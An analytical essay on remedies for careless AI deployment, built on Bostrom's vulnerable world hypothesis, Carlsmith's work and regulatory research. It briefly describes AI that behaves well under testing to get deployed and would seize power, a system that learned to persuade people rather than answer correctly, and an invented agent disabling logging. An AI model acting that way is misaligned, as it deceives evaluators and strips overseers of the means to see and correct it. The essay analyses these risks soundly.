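# Shaping developers' dispositions as a remedy for reckless AI deployment

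## Careless AI deployment and the idea of changing developers

A developer deploys AI carelessly when it puts a system to real use, inside or outside the company, without properly checking whether the system is dangerous, or while knowingly taking a risk that the benefits do not justify. Knowingly taking such a risk is, strictly speaking, reckless, but "careless" covers both cases here unless the difference matters. In both cases, the developer does not want anyone to get hurt.

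Most proposals for preventing careless AI deployment act on developers from outside, through bans, licences, inspections or treaties. Others aim to change developers' dispositions, meaning what they want, what they believe about the danger, and how they habitually work. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this kind of remedy for dangerous technologies in general and gave it a small supporting role. His conclusion may not apply to AI companies whose main fault is carelessness.

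### Why anyone would deploy a misaligned system

The danger comes mainly from misaligned AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines a system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. This can happen by accident, because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can instil behaviour they did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, a system trained on people's feedback got better at convincing them that its answers were correct, but did not get more answers right.

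Failures like these would seem to correct themselves, because nobody wants a product that misbehaves. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a philosophical analysis of whether AI systems might seize power from people, takes this objection seriously. People would mostly not fly if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, and few companies could sell house-cleaning robots that killed cats. Disasters also cost companies money. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders.

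Carlsmith concludes that the systems to worry about are the useful ones, which do well in testing and misbehave only in circumstances the tests did not cover. A sufficiently capable system might even behave well during testing because good behaviour gets it deployed. Carlsmith compares such systems to a species of engineered chimpanzee, cleverer than people, that scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, but they would take power for themselves if they got a good enough chance. Carlsmith expects that during a pandemic, even people who meant no harm and suspected the danger would find the pressure to use them very hard to resist.

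### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures human inventiveness as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it cannot un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons are a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed.

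The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technological development continues, the world will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

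The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is, and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many actors want money, power, status or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

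Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, with numbering that he extended as he went:

- Type 1: a technology makes mass destruction so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about.
- Type 2a: a technology gives powerful actors, such as states, both the ability to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use it.
- Type 2b: a great many actors each gain by doing a little damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
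- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and people of ordinary responsibility devastate civilisation by accident when they use it.

Bostrom's Type 0 may cover less careless AI deployment than it first appears to, because he reserves it for bad luck, where the actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination among them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, then working on the atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had shown a 1 per cent chance, with ten more years of study needed to settle the matter. The project's leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom classes this case as Type 2a, because rivalry would have pushed the leaders into the gamble. In an endnote he extends this reading to AI. In a race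 to build superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take bigger risks.

A developer who skips the tests without being under much pressure does not fit Bostrom's Type 2a. Such a developer does not fit Type 0 well either, since he has in mind people who give a new technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny. Bostrom's typology was not built around negligence, which is one reason to reexamine his conclusions about remedies.

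He names four ways in which the world could protect itself:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that there is no longer a large population of actors with a wide, recognisably human range of motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

The second is preference modification, Bostrom's term for changing the distribution of motives among the actors who could cause the harm. He places most of his hopes in policing and global governance, which he thinks could together stabilise most vulnerabilities. He calls preference modification a "useful adjunct", chiefly because he cannot imagine an intervention that would shrink the apocalyptic residual enough. The term covers only motives, and he discusses greater caution and better risk assessment separately. Proposals to change AI developers usually don't distinguish the three.

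Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely ever to become possible, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. Making AI developers more careful would be worthwhile at most points on that continuum, because a disaster far below Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold can still be terrible.

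### Malice, carelessness and pressure

Dangerous deployments have different sources, and a remedy that suits one may do nothing for another. Three invented cases show the difference.

In a case of malice, a small group takes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), removes its safeguards and uses it to attack hospital computer networks because it wants the hospitals to fail.

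In a careless deployment, a company might give a new AI agent control of its cloud servers a week before the safety team finishes testing it. The previous four agents were fine, and nobody thinks to wait. The agent turns off the logging that would have let engineers see what it was doing.

Competitive pressure can lead to careless deployment. For example, a company's managers might believe that their model needs another two months of testing, and they would gladly take the time if their competitors did the same. But when a rival announces a launch date, they launch before the rival does.

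If each developer learned exactly how much damage its model could do, the malicious group would be pleased and the careless company would be appalled. The managers under pressure would learn nothing new. They already had a fair idea of the risk and disliked it, but went ahead because they expected to lose if they alone waited.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, draws a similar distinction based on what a system's creators expected and intended. It separates weaponisation by criminals and states, where harm is the aim, from AI that turns out "worse than expected" and from "willful indifference", where creators allow harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. The last two correspond fairly closely to carelessness and recklessness. Another category covers harm that no single group is accountable for, as in a tragedy of the commons,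 and some effects of competition on developers belong there.

In real cases, the causes of reckless deployment are mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists economic incentives and strategic pressures among the influences on deployment decisions. These can make a company careless as well as frightened of its rivals, and a manager who dislikes testing may use the competition as an excuse. An incident seldom reveals how much each cause contributed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that its own pre-release models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face during an evaluation. That admission alone did not settle how far haste, oversight or bad luck was to blame.

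### What can change in a developer

Three parts of a disposition are open to change: preferences, beliefs about risk, and habits. Carlsmith models a deployment decision as a combination of what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and the costs and benefits they count. A simplified version of that model fits on one line. The developer deploys when

B > p × (L + w × H)

where B is the benefit it expects, p is the probability it assigns to the system causing a disaster, L is what the disaster would cost the developer itself, H is the harm to everyone else, and w is the weight the developer gives to other people's harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own).

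Suppose, for illustration, that deploying an AI system would bring in $100 million, while a disaster would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The true probability of disaster is 5 per cent, but the developer has not investigated carefully and thinks it is 0.5 per cent. It also ignores harm to others. It therefore calculates an expected loss of $5 million (0.5 per cent of $1 billion) and deploys, imposing an expected loss of $5 billion on everyone else.

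Correcting the developer's beliefs, so that p is 5 per cent, raises the cost to $50 million, and it still deploys. Changing its preferences instead, so that it gives harm to others a tenth of the weight it gives harm to itself, raises the cost to $55 million, and it still deploys. Making both changes raises the cost to $550 million, so it does not deploy. Other figures would give other results, and a big enough change in either quantity would prevent deployment by itself. But because the two quantities multiply each other, a developer that cares about others and underestimates the danger can be about as dangerous as one that understands the danger and does not care.

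Carlsmith lists several factors that affect how accurate p is, including the effort a developer puts into gathering evidence, the power of its tests, its past experience with alignment problems, and any deception by the system itself. A developer can improve most of these.

The formula assumes that somebody does the weighing, but people often act from habit instead. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI an idea from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. An organisation breaks one of its own safety norms and nothing bad happens. After enough uneventful repetitions, the violation becomes the normal way of working. The paper contrasts this with the "amoral calculator", who consciously weighs the costs and benefits of breaking a rule and breaks it when the benefits are greater. The company in the carelessness example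 had drifted in Vaughan's sense. Its staff may have cared about the public as much as they did a year earlier, and they may never have estimated a probability.

Changing habits therefore means changing routines, such as who has to sign off on a launch, whether missing test results stop it by default, and what happens to an engineer who objects. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story about a company whose employees keep complaining that its checks are inadequate, but the moment for a major change to a profitable strategy never seems to arrive. The employees have good preferences and roughly accurate beliefs, but the company has no routine that gives their complaints any effect.

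Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, changes a developer's payoffs rather than its disposition. Suppose a court would make the developer in the example pay a tenth of the harm to others. Its own loss L would rise from $1 billion to $11 billion, which would have the same effect on its decision as giving other people's harm a weight of one tenth. If the law were then removed, a developer that had come to care about others would stay careful, while one that had only feared the bill would go back to launching. Liability also doesn't help much while the developer still puts the danger at 0.5 per cent.

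Liability is still commonly proposed alongside the other measures, for mostly indirect reasons. A company that expects to pay for disasters has a motive to find out how likely they are, so liability can make its beliefs about risk more accurate. The company also has a motive to set up reviews and keep records, and these can become habits that outlast the fear of paying. Liability leaves the launch decision with the developer, whereas the policing that Bostrom favours would intervene to stop the act. It may also weaken competitive pressure, because it applies to rivals too. Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete hard to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, and suggests that liability, regulation and market forces may together explain this.

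### Where opinions divide

Bostrom allows only a small supporting role for changing AI developers' preferences, beliefs and habits to prevent careless deployment. The question is whether this approach can do more when backed by liability.

Disagreements about this remedy tend to concern three questions. The first is whether anyone can teach an organisation to be careful, or whether companies that look careful were careful to begin with. The second is whether developers stay careful under competition. Carlsmith describes a bad case in which one developer accepts more risk to gain a lead, the others accept more to keep up, and each must keep accepting more or drop out. The third is whether the remedy reaches the least careful developer. As more companies and governments become able to build dangerous systems, their beliefs and values will vary more, and it becomes more likely that at least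 one of them is overconfident or indifferent, however careful the rest have become.

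## Bostrom's case that changing preferences protects little

Bostrom argues against relying on preference modification because it would fail to reach some people. For three of his four types of vulnerability, he considers how many actors could cause the disaster and how many of them would have to act for it to happen. He holds the population roughly constant and asks only what would happen if its members wanted different things. He counts anything that makes actors act together, such as a treaty, as coordination and discusses it elsewhere.

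### A single remaining destroyer

Bostrom is most pessimistic about Type 1, the case of easy mass destruction. The more damage a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. He imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities might well escape destruction in that world, although an organisation like al-Qaeda in 2001 would be much more dangerous. If the same team could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

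Bostrom thinks people vary so much that someone will always be willing to set off such a weapon. Anyone picked at random has some small chance of wanting to, out of hatred, revenge or delusion, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

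If one person with the weapon is enough to cause devastation, shrinking the group willing to use it achieves nothing until the group reaches zero. Other technologies would take more people, such as a bomb that destroyed only one city. Devastation might then require a willing bomber in each of several hundred cities, but Bostrom calls that "still a very low bar". He finds it hard to imagine anything that would greatly reduce the threat, short of re-engineering human nature across the whole world.

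Bostrom argues that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by far less than half, and he thinks a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent is more plausible. He gave the same figures in *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 2019 conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences. He added that anyone who hoped to persuade potential destroyers would be competing with political parties, religions and education systems.

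The estimate rests on uncertainty about how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks it may be about equally likely that each user could kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone alive. His threshold for devastation, 15 per cent of humanity, is today about 1.2 billion people, so the number of attackers needed would be about 1,200, 120, 12, two or one. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

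Bostrom does not show his arithmetic, but a simple reconstruction gives his figures. Let M be the number of people who would use the technology to destroy, and N the number it would take, so that devastation follows whenever N is no greater than M. Assume that N is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude (any factor of ten) within a range that spans k of them, and that the range includes both M and half of M. Halving M then lowers the probability of devastation by

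log₁₀(2) / k ≈ 0.301 / k

With k = 3, the probability falls by about 10 percentage points, and with k = 6, by about 5. The list of attackers above, from one to 1,200, spans roughly three orders of magnitude. The formula gives percentage points, while Bostrom speaks of a share of the risk, but the two are nearly equal here because a Type 1 vulnerability by definition makes devastation extremely likely to begin with.

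On the same assumptions, persuading nine in ten destroyers would cut the risk by about 33 percentage points if k is 3 and 17 if k is 6. Persuading 99 in 100 would cut it by about 67 points if k is 3 and 33 if k is 6.

All this depends on spreading the probability evenly across orders of magnitude, which Bostrom says is "arguably" right. His assumption seems better than treating every whole number of attackers from 1 to 1,000 as equally likely to be the number needed, in which case halving a group of 1,000 destroyers would halve the risk. That alternative leaves only a 1 per cent chance that ten or fewer attackers would be enough, which is hard to defend when nobody knows how powerful the technology would be. Bostrom's estimate may even overstate how much persuasion would help. If all 8,000 members of the residual could get the weapon, halving them would leave 4,000, more than enough in all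 five cases.

### When only a few people can use the technology

Bostrom makes one exception for Type 1. A dangerous technology may at first be hard to use and need specialised equipment, so that for several years only a small, identifiable group could do harm with it, such as people with biological expertise who work in one kind of laboratory. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could make what he calls a "meaningful dent" in the risk and give governments time to introduce other protections before the technology spreads.

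After the anthrax attacks of 2001, access control became more important in bioscience. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must now assess the suitability of employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet those employees too. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in these controls. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer ones. The rules also focus on physical samples of microorganisms, while security experts increasingly worry about biological information and technology.

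Screening changes who gets the technology rather than what anyone wants. For Bostrom's purposes the effect is the same, because he cares about the mix of motives among the people who could cause the harm. The benefit lasts only while that group stays small.

### Great powers and everyday temptations

Bostrom is much more hopeful about Type 2a. The actors here are typically states, perhaps only two, so it could help a great deal if even a few became more peaceful. His main example is a world in which whichever nuclear power strikes first survives almost unharmed. Each side might then attack for fear that the other was about to. Bostrom thinks the situation would be far less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Neither would then have much reason to expect an attack, even with the same weapons.

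Bostrom admits that changing the attitudes of states seems difficult, but thinks it is easier than changing the minds of almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. This is his most favourable comment on preference modification, and it applies to AI developers racing each other, a case he also classes as Type 2a.

Even here, there may be more people to persuade than the number of states suggests. In a note on nuclear weapons, Bostrom cites the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who claimed that for much of the Cold War the United States delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command. Even more officers were physically able to launch without that authority. Changing presidents' preferences would not necessarily have changed those of the officers.

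For Type 2b, where many small harms add up, Bostrom imagines an action that almost anyone could take and that would save them a fraction X of their annual income. If half the world's population takes it, civilisation collapses. Few people would take it if X were zero, but more would as X rises.

He guesses that half the world would take the action for less than 1 per cent of income, which fits how little most people give to global charity. He concedes that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good. Suppose a moral transformation raises the tempting amount from 1 to 2 per cent of income. Someone who earns $20,000 a year would then hold out for $400 instead of $200. If the action saved $300, the transformation would prevent disaster. If it saved $150, people's existing scruples would have been enough, and if it saved $1,000, even the improved scruples would not be enough.

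The same problem would arise if people were less selfish than Bostrom thinks. If they already refused gains below 5 per cent of their income, doubling that threshold would help only where the gain lay between 5 and 10 per cent. Since nobody knows in advance whether the gain will be a tenth of a per cent or half a person's income, doubling it covers a small part of the possible range. Much the same reasoning applies to halving the number of destroyers.

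Bostrom concludes that preference modification would offer "only very partial protection", apart from indirect effects such as greater public support for strong governance.

### Caution and risk assessment

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom lists greater caution among specific countermeasures, alongside restricting access to materials. He gives it one short paragraph and calls it, together with more risk assessment, "a weak and limited strategy". He thinks greater care by a single actor may not help much with Type 2a and would do basically nothing for Type 1 or Type 2b.

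Changing preferences could help with Type 0, which covers accidents, but only if the actor whose decision matters most is the one who becomes more careful. It would still fail if incautious actors with access to the same technology rushed in before the world had found some other protection.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows what extra care might achieve. American scientists calculated that their new bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two main forms of lithium in it, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. The other, lithium-7, contributed even more energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

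Radioactive fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody wanted this, and the scientists had done the calculation. A more cautious team might have checked the assumption about lithium-7 first, but their caution would have helped less if a rival team had been about to test the same design without checking.

Bostrom is probably too quick to dismiss a delay of this kind. In another note he answers the excuse "if I don't develop it, somebody else will" by pointing out that a single developer has at least some effect on when a technology arrives. Even a month could matter if the technology is dangerous until someone builds defences against it, and a cautious actor may still have delayed it by that long even if others soon overtake them.

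Bostrom is more sceptical of asking people to hold back. In note 40 of the paper, he questions whether more caution would be desirable in general, rather than just where the worst outcome is global. He adds that urging voluntary restraint may not be very effective if the excessive risk-taking is a coordination problem, in which the risk-taker gains profit or prestige while the rest of the world bears the risk. In that case, the remedy may be stronger global governance. He leaves open how often excessive risk-taking has this cause.

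Bostrom thinks that risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure, and that it can raise risk by spreading dangerous information. Nielsen suspects that something similar happened with AI, where early warnings of the danger seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading companies. He offers this as an impression, without evidence.

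### Replies about who the dangerous people are

Bostrom says little about what makes someone a destroyer. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a 2025 reply in the journal that published Bostrom's paper, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the membership of the apocalyptic residual changes. He wants to know which experiences bring people into it.

Ćirković's answer is largely totalitarianism, meaning both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism has radicalised a significant fraction of the real residual too. He therefore worries that surveillance and policing, the remedies Bostrom favours,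 could lead towards totalitarianism and create more destroyers.

Bostrom recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged. He thinks some of those people may be reachable, because opposition to tyranny suggests an underlying moral sense. He does not expect the residual to shrink to zero, but says reducing it would buy time. He adds that even a Type 1 attack probably requires some minimum number of people to coordinate.

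The point about a minimum number does little to weaken Bostrom's estimate, which already allows for technologies that take many attackers. Bostrom also notes that hundreds of people who each destroy a city need not coordinate. Ćirković's main illustration is a novel, and he does not estimate how far deradicalisation could shrink the residual. On the reconstruction above, even a tenfold reduction would remove only a sixth to a third of the risk. The same arithmetic weakens his warning about surveillance, since doubling the residual would add no more than 5 to 10 points. His claim that policy can raise or lower the number of destroyers is more convincing.

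Cremer and Kemp (2021) disagree with Bostrom about where the danger comes from. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the academic study of human extinction, they argue that its main creators are military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states, which often control surveillance themselves. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge quotes a shorter version from Kemp, who describes the common source as "secretive, unchecked, power".

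The people who create a technology may not be the ones who use it to destroy. A state laboratory might publish a recipe that a lone attacker later follows, and Bostrom's argument about Type 1 would then hold no matter who wrote the recipe. But a company that builds an AI system and runs it on its own computers is both creator and user. If the danger comes mostly from organisations like that, it comes from a few identifiable actors, and Bostrom himself expects a change of attitude to help most when there are few actors. Cremer and Kemp do not draw this conclusion. They want democratic control over which risks to take, and they think bans and moratoriums deserve more attention than they get.

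Nielsen's conclusion is closer to Bostrom's. He does not want collective safety to depend on purely altruistic motives, because many aspects of safety are public goods, which markets undersupply. He would rather give developers a selfish reason to be safe, and raises the possibility of a tax on AI danger.

### What Bostrom leaves unargued about carelessness

Bostrom's worst cases concern malice, since one unpersuaded person is enough to cause devastation only if that person is looking for a way to do it. His discussion of preference modification covers Types 1, 2a and 2b but omits Type 0, where the disaster is an accident. Yet in a note he describes Type 0 as the limiting case of Type 1, one where devastation requires no ill-intentioned actors.

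In another note, about a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet, Bostrom remarks that the officials who fund such experiments may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about keeping risks low, than the public that pays for them. He stops short of asking whether officials with different priorities would have prevented the accident.

Bostrom's estimate that halving the number of destroyers removes only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk does not carry over to carelessness either. He is counting people who intend to cause destruction, so the risk depends on whether there are enough of them. A careless deployment, by contrast, may well cause no disaster. Suppose ten developers each carelessly deploy a system with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 40 per cent. If five of the developers become careful enough to eliminate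 their risk, it falls to 23 per cent. If all ten halve their risk, it falls to 22 per cent. In both cases, halving the carelessness removes nearly half of the risk.

This advantage shrinks as the gambles get worse. If a careless deployment were almost certain to cause disaster, one remaining careless developer would be enough, as in Type 1. The advantage also shrinks as the number of developers grows. Bostrom cites the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when actors share the same goals but judge the evidence differently. If enough of them can act alone, at least one is likely to make even a very unwise decision.

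Bostrom's brief remarks on caution mostly concern one actor who becomes more careful alone. Apart from global governance, he does not consider whether most of the relevant actors might become more careful at about the same time because they had learned the same facts or adopted the same working habits. His doubt about voluntary restraint applies to people who profit from a risk that others bear. That is true of many AI deployments, but not of a developer that would itself lose heavily in a disaster and has not checked how likely one is.

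## The case that carelessness can be reduced even where malice cannot

The case for trying to change careless developers rests mostly on the fact that, unlike terrorists, they do not want a disaster. Learning a fact they had missed, returning to a routine they had dropped or even paying a small fine may therefore be enough to change what they do. People in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who would cause a catastrophe even at great cost to themselves, would need different goals.

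Edward Teller, for example, worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the bomb project's laboratory at Los Alamos, did not need persuading that this would be bad. According to Bostrom, he told his superior and ordered more calculations. But the project did not wait for certainty, even though Oppenheimer wanted to avoid a disaster. The report he commissioned is dated 1946, a year after the first test. It found it unreasonable to expect the air to burn but still called further work "highly desirable".

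Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, are also few for now, and Bostrom makes an exception to his pessimism for small, identifiable groups of this kind. The exception may fit carelessness better than malice. A determined killer missed by laboratory screening will use the weapon on purpose, while a careless developer that nobody has persuaded to take more care is still dangerous but may get lucky or notice the problem in time. The exception applies only while the group stays small.

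### Why small penalties can work

Some of the best evidence that careless companies respond to mild pressure comes from factories. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz 1997) reviews two decades of research into why companies obey the law. Wayne Gray and the political scientist John Scholz found that plants became safer after inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration fined them, but the size of the fine made little difference. This did not fit the standard economic theory Scholz had started from, in which a company breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected punishment.

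Their explanation is that an inspection with a fine makes managers look at hazards they had overlooked. The fines were tiny, but accidents are expensive, and managers wanted to avoid them once they knew about the danger. Busy managers deal with whatever worries them most and settle for "good enough" elsewhere, so risks in a neglected area can climb to a level they would reject if they looked. Scholz thinks this is also why plants get safer after a major accident.

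The lesson from factory safety applies less well to AI, because an accident in a plant costs the plant money, whereas an AI disaster might fall mostly on other people. In the earlier numerical example, the developer that learned the true risk but ignored harm to others still deployed. Drawing attention to a risk is enough only if the developer's own losses, properly counted, outweigh the benefit, or if the developer already cares enough about others.

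The inspectors could also recognise a hazard when they saw one. Scholz notes that companies are especially likely to overlook risks whose warning signs are rare and hard to interpret, as with unlikely but very costly accidents. Companies usually discover a new product's commercial potential long before its harm, and no single company has much reason to pay for knowledge that would protect everybody. Telling an AI developer to look harder achieves less if nobody knows what to look for, and developers' estimates of the risk are noisy. Scholz recommends overlapping checks by the company, insurers and regulators, because each has different experience and may catch what the others miss.

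### Matching the remedy to the cause

Carelessness is only one reason why companies do dangerous things. Scholz and another political scientist, Robert Kagan, interviewed American regulators and company managers and arrived at three explanations for corporate lawbreaking, which Corneliussen (2004), in *Justifying Non-Compliance*, compares with later research:

- **Calculation.** The company breaks the law because obeying would cost more than the expected penalty. In one well-known case, executives at Ford compared the cost of redesigning a car with a price they had put on the lives that would be lost without the redesign, and carried on making the car.
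- **Principled disagreement.** Managers normally obey the law but think a particular rule is arbitrary or unreasonable. Those whom Kagan and Scholz interviewed complained of badly trained inspectors, pointless paperwork and officials who treated them like criminals.
- **Incompetence.** The company would have obeyed if it had been better run. Subordinates take short cuts and hide them from their managers, or safety engineers lack the authority to make anyone listen. Sometimes each employee does something legal, and only the combination breaks the law.

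Kagan and Scholz match a different remedy to each explanation of why companies break rules: punishment for those that calculate they will gain from it, negotiation for those that disagree with the rules, and education for the incompetent. They warn that a regulator who relies on one explanation will do harm when another is true.

The same causes that lead companies to break the law can lead an AI developer to ignore good safety practice, even when doing so is legal. A calculating developer knows roughly how likely a disaster is and decides that the benefit is worth the risk, so it needs a larger penalty. A developer that disagrees on principle believes the risk is tiny. Fining it may only confirm its view that regulators don't understand the technology, and evidence that it would accept as fair has a better chance of changing its behavior. An incompetent developer may never have estimated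 the risk, so it needs training and a person with the authority to stop a launch.

The remedy therefore looks most promising if incompetence and honest disagreement are common. Kagan and Eugene Bardach guessed that about 20 per cent of regulated companies were "bad apples", though they thought this figure was almost certainly too high for most regulatory programmes. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 5 per cent of people would try to evade any rule, 20 per cent would obey automatically, and the rest would go along as long as the authorities punished the evaders.

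These proportions probably do not carry over to AI. *Building Better Compliance* notes that they vary between industries and over time, and that refusal to comply might become normal in an industry under economic stress, or where complying is expensive and violations are hard to detect. Checking a frontier model thoroughly takes time that a developer could spend selling it, and outsiders can rarely tell how thorough the check was. But if the proportions can get worse, they can presumably also improve.

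It is also hard to tell which explanation applies. Corneliussen studied a small Norwegian company that made biological products with genetically modified bacteria, under a licence that required it to report every accident. When the company applied to renew the licence, the Institute of Public Health asked for its test results. The company then admitted that at least 8 of its 142 waste releases that year had contained bacteria it had not fully inactivated, and that in 5 releases it had not properly broken up antibiotic-resistance genes. It had reported none of this, and said it had been unsure when to inform the Institute. Corneliussen found that incompetence, disagreement and calculation were all possible explanations, but that none of them fitted the company's behaviour neatly.

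The Institute still made progress without settling the question. A routine request for test results revealed the releases, and the company said it was already taking steps to correct the problem.

Regulators can also start gently and see how a company responds. Scholz describes inspectors who overlook minor violations by companies with a good record, punish deliberate violators heavily, and cooperate again once a company has shown good faith. One study found that areas using this approach reduced workplace injuries more efficiently than areas with a less flexible policy of deterrence. Scholz still thinks heavy penalties are essential, because the largest penalty a regulator can credibly threaten determines how much it can get every other company to do.

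### What halving the risk achieves

Developers make risky decisions repeatedly, so a small improvement in each decision can add up, or can get lost in the total. Suppose that developers make n decisions, each with a probability p of causing an irreversible disaster. If the decisions are independent and p stays the same, the probability of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the probability that one decision does no harm, and (1 − p)^n is the probability that n decisions all do no harm.

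If each of 50 independent decisions has a 1 per cent risk of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 39.5 per cent. If better habits halve the risk of each decision, that chance falls to 22.2 per cent. With 500 decisions, the same halving only reduces it from 99.3 to 91.8 per cent. Lowering it to about 39 per cent would require cutting the risk of each decision from 1 to 0.1 per cent.

Over a long enough period, the case for moderate improvement has much the same problem as the case for halving the number of destroyers. But halving p, the chance that a decision leads to disaster, doubles the average number of decisions before the first disaster from 100 to 200, however many lie ahead. If developers make 50 such decisions a year, the average time before the first disaster rises from two years to four.

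The value of those two years depends on whether anyone uses them to develop a defence. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability begins when someone discovers the dangerous technology and ends when the world can afford adequate protection against it. If a good defence against misaligned AI arrives after 50 decisions, the more careful developers will have cut the total risk over the dangerous period by nearly half. If no defence ever arrives, they will only have postponed the disaster, although Bostrom remarks that many people would prefer even an unavoidable disaster to happen later.

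Nick Bostrom proposes a principle of "differential technological development", which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A careful developer does some of this unintentionally by taking time over its tests.

The calculation so far treats all decisions as equally risky. Suppose instead that five developers make ten decisions each. One of them is careless and runs a risk of 10 per cent each time, while the other four run a risk of 0.1 per cent. P is 66.5 per cent. Here is what various improvements would do:

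- If the four careful developers became perfect, P would fall to 65.1 per cent.
- If the careless developer halved its risk, P would fall to 42.5 per cent.
- If the careless developer became as careful as the other four, P would fall to 4.9 per cent.

The average developer's disposition is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A campaign that made four out of five companies extremely careful might achieve almost nothing if the fifth stayed careless, and real developers do differ in how careful they are. Even so, the careless developer in this example only has to do what its competitors already do.

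### When the assumptions fail

Developers' risks may not be independent, because developers may share a blind spot, such as a training method with a flaw that none of their tests detects. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such a flaw exists. If it does, each deployment has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and if it doesn't, there is no risk. The average risk per decision is then 1 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 decisions would be 39.5 per cent. With the shared flaw it is 18.5 per cent, because there is an 80 per cent chance that no flaw exists.

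In this case, if every developer took more care and halved the 5 per cent, P would fall only to 14.4 per cent. If shared research halved the chance that the flaw was there, P would fall to 9.2 per cent. When every developer is making the same mistake, finding it matters more than each company being cautious on its own.

P, the chance of at least one disaster, is the right measure if the first disaster is final. If the world can recover, the number of disasters matters too. Halving p, the chance of disaster per decision, always halves the expected number, from 0.5 to 0.25 over 50 decisions and from 5 to 2.5 over 500, so the benefit doesn't disappear over a long period. Developers would also learn from the first disaster, as factory managers do from a serious accident. Reducing carelessness is therefore a better remedy for damage that people can repair than for the extinction-level outcomes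 that most worry Bostrom's readers.

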